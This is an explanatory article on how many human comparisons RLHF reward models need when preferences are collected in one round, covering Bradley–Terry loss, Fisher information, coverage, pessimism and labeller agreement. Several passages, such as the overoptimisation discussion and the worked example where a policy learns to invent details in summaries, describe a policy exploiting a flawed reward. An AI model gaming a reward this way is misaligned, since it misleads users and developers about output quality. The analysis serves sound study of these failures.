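# How many human preferences reward learning needs when they are collected in a single session

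## Learning a reward model from one round of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Each pick is called a comparison, or preference label. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to score outputs in a way that predicts which ones people would pick. The system, called the policy, is then trained to produce outputs that score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers later used the method to make language models summarise text and follow instructions. Each comparison takes a person's time, so it matters how much a reward model can learn when the developer collects all the comparisons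 once, before training.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

Summaries of Reddit posts make a convenient example, because Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, documented the whole process. They started with 123,169 posts and a language model that had already learned to imitate summaries by the posts' own authors. One pass through the method goes like this:

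1. The developer draws a post, which serves as the prompt. In one of theirs, a young man asks for tips before his first ever date, at the beach.
2. The language model writes two summaries. It picks each next word partly at random, so two attempts at the same post differ. Suppose summary A mentions that he is nervous and that the pair will cycle there, and summary B leaves both out. (Stiennon and colleagues also mixed in human-written summaries and the output of other models.)
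3. A person reads the post and both summaries and picks A. That is one comparison.
4. After thousands of such picks, the developer fits the reward model. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a post and its summary.
5. The policy starts as the same language model. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring summaries more likely. No person takes part in this step.

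The policy does not maximise the raw score $r$. For a post $x$ and summary $y$ it maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log term over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of summary, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model trained. Without some such brake the policy runs into overoptimisation, where a rising score goes with worse summaries.

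### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4, and a person chooses A. The scores differ by 0.8, so the formula gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss here is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the person had chosen B, it would have been −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons,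 and this comparison pushes the two scores further apart. A choice of B would have pushed them together more than twice as strongly, because the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the summary the person didn't choose.

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% and the same loss, so comparisons can't determine where the scale's zero is. Stiennon and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

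The formula also applies to other kinds of output. Christiano and colleagues showed people video clips one or two seconds long and applied the formula to the total predicted reward of each clip. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption changes the loss little when the two scores are close, but it reduces the effect of a mistaken answer when they are far apart. If the scores differ by 8 and the person picks the lower one, the loss is about 3 instead of about 8.

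Giving each output a single score is still a strong assumption, because it implies that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point to evidence that people break this rule, and a population with different tastes can break it even when each member is consistent. They trained an alternative model that takes both responses as input and assigns no separate scores. With the same starting model and data, it did about as well as a Bradley–Terry reward model on chat and safety, and clearly better on reasoning (80.7% against 74.2% for the smaller of two models). Bradley–Terry remains the default, partly because training a policy requires a score for one output at a time.

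### What may change between one question and the next

Stiennon and colleagues alternated between labelling and retraining several times as labels accumulated. A developer can also do this once, with every comparison made on outputs that existed before the first question. The result is single-session data, which is not a standard term. Most papers say "offline", but they define it differently. Ye and colleagues mean a dataset that exists before learning starts, with no further questions. Stiennon and colleagues applied the word to their own alternation between large batches of labelling and retraining. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found no agreed definition. It counts RLHF as online even when the reward model never changes, because the policy still receives fresh scores.

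The methods can be sorted more cleanly by how earlier answers can affect the next question. In single-session collection they have no effect, so question 10,000 would have been the same however people answered the first 9,999.

If the developer lets earlier answers influence later data collection, they can affect the choice of pairs, the policy that produces the outputs, or both. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) considers only the choice of pairs. The learner starts with a pool of responses and uses each batch of answers to choose the next pairs, which is called active querying. This is fully interactive when each batch contains one pair, and takes a single session when one batch contains all of them. Even in a single session, the developer can choose pairs deliberately rather than at random, and the paper's method selects the most statistically informative pairs before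 any answers are collected.

Changing the policy is a bigger step, since people then judge outputs that did not exist when the project began. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, set out the options on a common footing of 200,000 prompts in batches of 64:

| Collection | Where the next pair comes from | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session | The starting policy, throughout | Once, after all 200,000 comparisons |
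| Periodic | The policy from the last retraining | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | The policy as it now stands | After every 64 comparisons |

Periodic collection on this schedule trains a reward model and a policy from scratch about eight times, while the online version makes about 3,000 small updates to the existing ones. The online version still picks each pair at random from sixteen samples, so only the policy that generates the samples changes. A further variant also uses the reward model's uncertainty to pick the pair.

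The distinction between periodic and online collection is blurry. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gathered labels throughout training and called their system online, yet they refitted the reward model only 19 times after the initial fit. Single-session collection is clearly distinct from both, because in their formula for the labelling schedule it is the limit where the initial number of labels equals the total.

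### Three things "one-shot" can mean

"One-shot" reward learning can mean three things. The first is a single round of data collection, as above. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) uses the term in roughly this sense when it contrasts recurring reward-model training with "a one-shot preprocessing stage". The second is a single session, perhaps an hour long, in which a system learns what one person wants. The third is collecting only one judgement for each pair.

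A single session can include more than one round of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they judged themselves in under an hour. The clips came from the robot's policy while it trained, so earlier answers shaped the behaviour shown in later questions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To limit costs, they had a single contractor judge most comparisons, but they collected the judgements over a long period and in more than one round. About 40 contractors worked on the project, and some of the outputs they judged came from policies that had already trained on earlier comparisons. A single round can also include repeated judgements if the developer sends the same pair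 to several people, as Ziegler and colleagues did with 5% of their queries, each of which went to five labellers.

All three senses matter, and a good result in one does not carry over to the others. A single round raises the problem of coverage, meaning how well the compared outputs represent those the trained policy will later produce. An hour with one person can have excellent coverage but allow too few questions. A single judgement of a pair cannot show whether people disagree about it or one person made a mistake.

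### What a count of comparisons buys

Sample efficiency is the performance reached with a given number of comparisons, or the number needed to reach a given performance. It therefore depends on the measure of performance, and the literature uses three.

The easiest measure of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. The developer keeps some comparisons out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the output that the person chose. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and no reward model gets close to 100%, because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ye and colleagues put the accuracy of reward models in practice at around 70%.

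Gold reward after optimisation measures the policy instead. A large reward model, called the gold reward model, stands in for people and labels the comparisons. A second reward model learns from those labels, a policy trains on the second model, and the gold model then scores what the policy produces. In robotics and games, a programmed reward can replace the gold model. Asghari and colleagues used a gold model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro to train a much smaller policy, and could use 200,000 labels because no human had to provide them. However, their simulated person draws each choice from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the learner's main assumption about people is guaranteed to hold in the simulation.

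Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's output to a baseline's. It is the measure closest to what a developer wants, provided the judge is a person, but it depends on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

Different measures of quality can rank reward models differently. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to write. The reward variance is then low, and the policy has only a very small gradient to learn from. In their bound,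 the training time needed for a fixed gain grows at least as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. They proved the result about perfect accuracy for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with it.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that PPO produced about equally good policies from reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. A developer who bought more comparisons to raise a reward model's score from the bottom of that range to the top would see almost no improvement in the trained policy.

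One paper can fairly be cited as evidence that 5,000 labels are enough or that 60,000 are. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and human judges split 48 to 52 between a policy trained with 5,000 labels and one trained with 20,000. In a companion experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the labels instead of humans, and it took 20,000 to 60,000 labels for the policy to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. The two experiments used models of different sizes and different notions of cheerfulness, so this is not a controlled comparison. Label counts are also hard to compare across papers because a label can mean different things. Each of Ziegler's labels was a choice of the best of four continuations, while InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at once, and a full ranking of four responses contains six comparisons.

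### Why a developer would stop at one round

The first reason to collect comparisons in a single round is cost. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes having a person respond to every output during training as ideal but usually unaffordable, so practitioners use a fixed dataset instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also describes online collection as more expensive, because someone has to gather customised data while training runs. This argument concerns the price of each comparison, so the saving can disappear if a single round needs many more comparisons to get the same result.

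Quality control may be the better reason. Ziegler and colleagues ran a fully online system and came away wary of it. By the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model, and they often noticed a fall in data quality only after a training run had finished. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training broke all of them at once. With a single round the developer can inspect the comparisons, throw some out and have others redone before any model sees them. (Their own recommendation was a middle course of large batches, and Stiennon and colleagues took it.)

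A finished dataset can also be reused after the project ends. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and used fixed subsets of them to train and compare reward models of seven sizes, which is hard to do when every model generates its own questions. But old comparisons are less suited to new models. *RewardBench 2* found that policies did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, reports a working assumption among developers that the best comparisons are of outputs from the current family of models.

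Commercial buyers usually collect comparisons over several rounds. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and a smaller deal as about $500,000. Buyers spend the first weeks calibrating the instructions, and they expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A developer who takes everything in one delivery cannot correct a misread instruction in a later batch.

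## What a comparison reveals and how error falls with their number

A developer who buys every comparison at once has to choose the number in advance, and the right number depends on how much each comparison reveals. The easiest case to calculate is a reward that is a weighted sum of features. A feature is any number that describes an output, such as 1 if a summary names the writer's main problem and 0 if it doesn't. An output with features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ then has the score

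$$r = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d$$

and learning the reward means estimating the $d$ weights $\theta$.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so any feature with the same value in both outputs cancels. If both summaries name the main problem, the person's choice doesn't show how much naming it matters. In the extreme case, comparing two identical alternatives provides no information, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes.

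### The Fisher information of one answer

Take a single weight $\theta$ and two outputs whose feature values differ by $x$. Let $p$ be the probability that the person picks A. If they do pick A, the logarithm of the probability of that answer changes with $\theta$ at the rate $(1-p)x$. If they pick B, the rate is $-px$. Fisher information is the average of the squared rate:

$$I = p\,(1-p)^2x^2 + (1-p)\,p^2x^2 = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

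Information from independent comparisons adds up, and the standard error of a good estimate is about one over the square root of the total. With $x = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, each comparison contributes 0.25, so 100 of them contribute 25 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Comparisons | Pairs in which the feature differs | $p$ in those pairs | Standard error |
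|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. If a feature differs in only 5% of pairs, a developer needs 2,000 comparisons to reach the precision that 100 would give if the feature differed in every pair.

A 95% preference corresponds to a weight of 2.9, so an error of 0.46 leaves the weight's exact size uncertain but not its sign. The sign is enough for a policy that only has to choose the better of two outputs. Suppose the true weight is 1, so that people pick the better output 73% of the time. Going from 20 comparisons to 80 halves the standard error, from 0.5 to 0.25, but it cuts the chance that the majority favours the worse output from about 1.5% to about six in a million. Some theoretical results measure the error in the reward and others measure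 the loss from acting on it, and the error and the loss can fall at very different rates.

Larger feature differences make a comparison more informative, up to a point. They increase $x^2$, but they also make the answer more predictable, which shrinks $p(1-p)$. For a single weight, the product $x^2p(1-p)$ peaks when people choose the better output about 92% of the time. The feature difference at that peak depends on the weight, which the developer is trying to learn. Before seeing any answers, a developer planning a single round can make sure that the features vary, but has to guess the weights to choose comparisons of the right difficulty.

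Ranking good outputs can take many more comparisons when each is compared only with the same weak baseline. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses a case with one poor output and two good ones whose scores differ by 2. Suppose the scores are 0, 6 and 8. People pick either good output over the poor one more than 99% of the time, so their answers give almost no information about which good output is better. Estimating the gap between the good outputs by comparing each with the poor one equally often takes about 700 times as many comparisons as comparing them with each other. The example concerns online methods that pair each new output with one from the starting policy, but the arithmetic is the same in a single round.

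### Features that vary together

With several features, $x$ becomes a list of differences, one for each feature, and the information becomes a matrix, $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. A dataset can then vary every feature and still fail to separate the effects of two of them.

Suppose that in 95 of 100 pairs one summary is both more accurate and longer, and that in the other five the summaries differ only in accuracy. With $p$ near 0.5, the sum of the weights on accuracy and length has a standard error of about 0.2, but the weight on accuracy alone has a standard error of 0.89. The reward model could easily give length much of the weight that belongs to accuracy. It would still predict most choices well, but a policy trained on it would learn to write long summaries.

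The theory therefore refers to directions instead of features. A direction is a combination of feature changes, such as "more accurate but not longer", and the data may contain many pairs along one direction and hardly any along another. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) spreads the comparisons out using D-optimal design, a classical criterion that favours sets of pairs that minimise the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix. This determinant measures the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

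### The square-root bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this reasoning into a guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. They assume a weighted-sum reward, features fixed in advance, and people who choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. (Careless labelling would be an extra source of error.) Their estimate is the one that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. When the data vary in every direction that matters, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

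$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}}$$

The symbols mean:

- $\hat\theta$ is the list of estimated weights and $\theta^\star$ the list of true ones.
- $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ the number of features.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, for example 0.05.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over all the pairs in the dataset. It records how much the pairs vary in each direction.
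- $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take, given limits on the size of the features and weights.
- $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem, and whose value they leave unspecified.

Small errors in the weights cause small errors in the predicted score gap between the two outputs of each pair. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square size of those score-gap errors over the pairs that people judged. Doubling the number of features requires about twice as many comparisons to keep the same error, and halving the error requires four times as many.

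The bound shows how error falls as comparisons are added, but it can't tell us how many to collect. Its constant $C$ is unknown, and it treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the worst one possible. As a result, it scales with $1/\gamma$, while the standard error from the Fisher calculation scales with $1/\sqrt\gamma$. In the example with one weight and a 95% preference, 100 comparisons gave a standard error of 0.46, while the corresponding factor in the bound, $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, is 2.1.

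Zhu and colleagues also cover rankings like those InstructGPT's labellers made. When rankings are split into pairs, $n$ in their bound still counts rankings, so the six pairs from a ranking of four don't count as six independent comparisons. They proved that, for large samples, fitting whole rankings is more efficient than splitting them into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. In simulations with three features, fitting whole rankings had a larger advantage for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

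### A direction that nobody asked about

The left-hand side of the bound can be tiny even when the reward model is badly wrong, because a direction missing from the data contributes nothing to $\Sigma$.

Suppose a summary's true score gives a weight of $+1$ to naming the main problem and $-3$ to adding an invented detail, and the starting policy never invents details. A developer collects 400 comparisons of its summaries, and the two summaries in each pair differ only in whether they name the problem. The learned weight on naming the problem then has a standard error of about 0.11. The comparisons carry no information about the weight on invented details, so it stays at its initial value, say $+0.2$.

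The policy is now trained to produce the summary with the highest learned reward. The learned reward is 1.0 for a summary that names the problem and 1.2 for one that also invents a detail, so the policy learns to invent details. Its true score is $-2$, when it could have been 1. Collecting 40,000 comparisons of the same kind would cut the first error to 0.011 but would not change this loss in true score.

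Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would not reveal this problem, because those pairs come from the same summaries. Standard generalisation bounds have the same limitation. For example, *LEASE* (2024), a paper on sample-efficient offline learning from preferences, bounds the error on new comparisons using the richness of the set of possible reward functions, but the bound applies only if the new comparisons come from the same distribution as the old ones.

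Closing the gap takes few comparisons. With 20 pairs in which one summary contains an invented detail, people would reject the invention about 19 times. In this simple setting, the developer can check the coverage of a single round before paying for any labels, because $\Sigma$ depends only on which pairs the developer chose. But somebody has to know that invented details are a feature worth varying.

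### Acting on the worst plausible reward

Pessimism is a way to train a policy safely when some directions remain uncertain. The method of Zhu and colleagues first computes the plain estimate $\hat\theta$, then collects all the weights close enough to $\hat\theta$ to be plausible under the bound above. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights would assign to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In effect, this subtracts from each policy's estimated value an amount proportional to the uncertainty about that value.

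They proved that the precaution can be necessary with an example of four outputs. A third feature is zero for all of them, so two features describe them fully:

| Output | Features | True score | Plain estimate after one unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The dataset has $n-1$ comparisons between outputs 1 and 2, and a single comparison between outputs 2 and 3. Output 3 is better than output 2, but people choose output 2 about 27% of the time. If that happens in the only comparison that involves the first feature, the best fit raises that feature's weight as far as the limits allow. The plain policy then picks output 1 or 2 and loses at least a full point. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes. (The proof as written argues this for more than 500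 comparisons.)

The pessimistic policy avoids outputs 1 and 2 because only one answer supports their high scores and the deduction for uncertainty never shrinks. It can still find output 4, which appears in no comparison. Output 4 differs from output 3 in the same way that output 1 differs from output 2, so $n-1$ comparisons provide information about it. Coverage therefore depends on the features of good outputs, even if the outputs themselves are absent from the data. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each size. The plain policy continued to perform poorly, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

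The guarantee for pessimism multiplies the square-root bound by a coverage term:

$$\left\lVert\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi(\pi^\star)] - v\right) \right\rVert$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\phi(\pi^\star)]$ is the list of the best policy's average features, and $v$ is a reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature values in the data as $v$. Subtracting $v$ removes features that every output shares, which comparisons can't measure and which don't affect the choice between outputs. The term is large when the best policy's average features differ from $v$ in directions where the pairs hardly vary. For a single feature that differs in a share $f$ of the pairs, the term equals $1/\sqrt f$. When $f$ is 5%, this is about 4.5, the same as the ratio between the standard errors of 0.89 and 0.2 in the first table.

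The coverage condition requires this term to stay bounded. This is fairly mild, because the data need to cover only the best policy's features and can leave bad features unexplored. The example with summaries satisfies the condition because the best summary invents nothing. The pessimistic policy also avoids invention, because the weight on invention could be very negative. But if the extra detail were useful context with a true weight of $+3$, the pessimistic policy would still avoid it and lose three points.

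Even when the data don't cover the best policy, the pessimistic policy is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy they do cover. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) states its result in the same form, for any comparison policy with a finite relative condition number. That number roughly measures how much more the policy's features vary than the dataset's in the direction where the mismatch is worst.

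### When the plain estimate is good enough

The four-output example depends on a pair that appears only once, however many comparisons the developer buys. If the pair made up 1% of the data, 10,000 comparisons would include it about 100 times, and one unlucky answer would have little effect. For this reason, recent papers are more favourable to the plain estimate.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) studies single-session data in which the starting policy generates every output. The learner finds the exact best-fitting reward and then simply maximises it. For a fixed set of possible rewards, and under the paper's conditions, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so each tenfold cut in the loss takes a fixed number of extra comparisons. If the loss instead fell as one over the square root of the number of comparisons,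 a tenfold cut would take a hundred times as many comparisons in total.

The two results don't conflict. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can beat the square-root rate in the worst case, but their worst case changes with $n$. As the data grow, the gap between the best two outputs shrinks, so it stays hard to detect. The 2026 result keeps the possible rewards fixed while the data grow. The gaps therefore stay the same size, and after enough comparisons the learner will almost always pick the right output, as the majority did in the example with 80 comparisons.

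For a developer who can collect comparisons only once, the constants in the exponential bound may matter more than the rate. An output that the starting policy produces once in a million attempts will probably not appear among 100,000 comparisons, and an asymptotic formula is little help with it. If training later makes that output common, the developer still needs pessimism or some other safeguard.

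### From fixed features to neural networks

Zhu and colleagues assume that a pretrained language model supplies the reward model's features and that only the last layer trains, but they acknowledge that InstructGPT's reward model could adjust all its layers. *Reviving The Classics* makes the same simplification when it calculates Fisher information from the output of the second-to-last layer. This is a reasonable way to choose pairs, since pretraining has already produced many useful features. But in a real reward model the other layers train too, which changes the features and the directions that looked well covered.

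Zhu and colleagues also analysed rewards that aren't linear in their parameters. Their bound for these rewards has an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change. This term doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they left open whether a better analysis could remove it.

Another approach counts the functions that the model could represent instead of relying on parameters. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) includes a lemma of this kind for a fixed dataset. Suppose one of $N$ candidate functions correctly predicts people's choice probabilities. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared errors of the best-fitting candidate, summed over all the comparisons, are at most $\log(N/\delta)$. For a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that limit is about 17. The typical error in a predicted probability is therefore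 at most about 13 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 4 with 10,000.

The same calculation fails for a large network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Guaranteeing a typical error of 10 points would take more than a trillion comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained useful reward models on fewer than 65,000, so the number of parameters can't determine how much data is needed. Pretraining and the training procedure must rule out nearly all possible functions beforehand, and we can't use the lemma to measure how many remain.

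Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the fixed features and proved a bound for deep networks directly. Ignoring constants, the loss from choosing the output with the highest learned score shrinks as

$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

where $N$ is now the number of comparisons, $d$ is the dimension of the network's input, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how clear people's preferences are. It is high when, for most prompts, the best output beats each alternative with a probability well above one half.

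In this formula, clear preferences greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to lower the loss. With $\beta = 2$ and a two-dimensional input, halving the loss takes about 8 times as many comparisons when $\alpha$ is close to 1, and about 512 times as many when it is close to 0. This is consistent with the Fisher calculation, in which 50–50 choices were the most informative, because Luo and colleagues measure the loss from choosing the wrong output. A strong preference makes that choice easy even though it leaves the exact weight uncertain.

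The input dimension matters even more. At $d = 10$ the same two factors become 128 and about 2 million, and the input to a language model has thousands of dimensions. Taken literally, the bound rules out learning from any feasible number of comparisons. Since reward models do learn, the variation that matters to people probably has far fewer dimensions than the text. Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption, remarking that meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface.

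### Whether one round can cover a language model's outputs

The coverage condition may be harder to carry over to language models than the square-root rate. Ye and colleagues proved a single-session guarantee for general preference functions, again using pessimism and a coverage coefficient, but argued that this coefficient "probably explodes" in practice. They cite training runs in which the policy's responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (over 70 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. They also considered using responses from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to train a 2-billion-parameter one, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 between them.

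These figures are a serious warning but not conclusive, because they measure how much the probabilities of whole texts change, while the coefficient compares prediction errors. A response can be extremely improbable word for word and still have familiar features, as output 4 did. Nobody can check this directly for a language model, because that would require knowing which features the reward model relies on outside its training data.

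Exact pessimism is also impractical for a large network. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the usual KL penalty instead, but it's a rough substitute because it penalizes every move away from the starting policy, including moves whose value thousands of comparisons have already established.

### Long behaviours and mixed data

When people compare whole sequences of actions, such as clips of a robot, a feature cancels if its total is the same in both sequences, even if it occurs at different moments. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error from single-session data of this kind. The bound's leading term is proportional to $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the best policy. To keep the error at the same share of the highest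 possible total, a sequence twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Other constants in the bound also depend on the range of the totals and can raise the requirement further. In the version by Zhu and colleagues, $\gamma$ can shrink exponentially with length, because the totals of two long sequences may be so far apart that the answer is almost certain.

These bounds all concern how accurately comparisons determine a reward or the policy based on it. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead study how much reward one can achieve using the comparisons, and find a much slower, logarithmic law.

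*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with a fixed set of comparisons from an imperfect rater and then asks about $K$ more pairs. The setting has a finite number of states and actions. The bound on the final policy's loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt K$. It also depends on how far from optimal a policy built from the initial data may be, and on the chance that the policy is even worse than that. Halving that distance and quartering that chance lowers the bound about as much as asking four times as many later questions.

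In this model, two numbers describe the rater, one for how deliberately the person chooses and one for how well they know the true reward. If the deliberateness number is zero, the answers are coin flips and carry no information about the reward. The first dataset still has some value, because its recorded sequences show how the environment responds to each action.

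## What a pair judged only once cannot tell

Large preference datasets typically contain one judgement per pair. Suppose one person compared two summaries and chose A. They may have a firm preference that most people share. They may also have found the two about equal, misread one of them, or have a firm preference that other people don't share. The dataset contains the same label in all four cases, and the difference appears only if somebody judges the pair again:

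| Reason for the label "A" | Same person, asked later | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm preference that others share | A | A |
| Nearly a coin toss | A or B | A or B |
| Slip | Usually B | Usually B |
| Firm preference that others don't share | A | Split, or B |

### Agreement between people

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

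These figures fit very different situations. Perhaps every pair has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it 83% of the time. Or perhaps experts always agree on 43% of pairs and are equally likely to choose either option on the other 57%. Both would produce about 71% agreement between two experts and unanimity among three on about 57% of pairs, so the third opinion doesn't show which is true. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but that is true only in the second situation. In the first, a reward model that always chose the right answer would match 83% of individual labels.

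Sometimes two people disagree only about whether a comparison is a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, chose opposite winners on 10%, and split between a tie and a winner on the remaining 46%. If the form had forced a choice, many of those labels would have been close to random.

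Extra opinions also help less when they all come from one group. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines part of MultiPref, a public dataset with four judgements per pair from crowdworkers and experts combined. The crowd majority and the expert majority chose opposite winners in 9.2% of pairs, though chance probably explains some of these reversals because each pair has so few judgements. Asking more crowdworkers would establish the crowd's answer more precisely, but wouldn't bring it closer to the experts'. The reversals cancelled out when the paper ranked the six language models in the data, but they may not do so for a reward model, which trains on individual pairs.

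### The same person after a delay

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses in total again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, this difference could be chance. We'd expect about the same overall rate from someone who picks their usual favorite in 80% of judgments, since the probability of making the same choice twice would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

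Asking the same question many times helps distinguish people whose answers vary from people who consistently disagree with each other. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in each of up to ten sessions. On the most contested pair, answers split 53 to 47, but the average participant gave their own most common answer 86% of the time. If everyone had answered at random with the same 53 to 47 odds, that figure would have been about 60%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady views. On the three uncontested pairs the figure was about 99%, so slips were rare. They may be more common when people read two long responses instead of a short list of facts.

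People can also change an answer because they have changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of the same kind of choice. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, and some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Taking the majority of such a person's answers would mix an old view with a new one.

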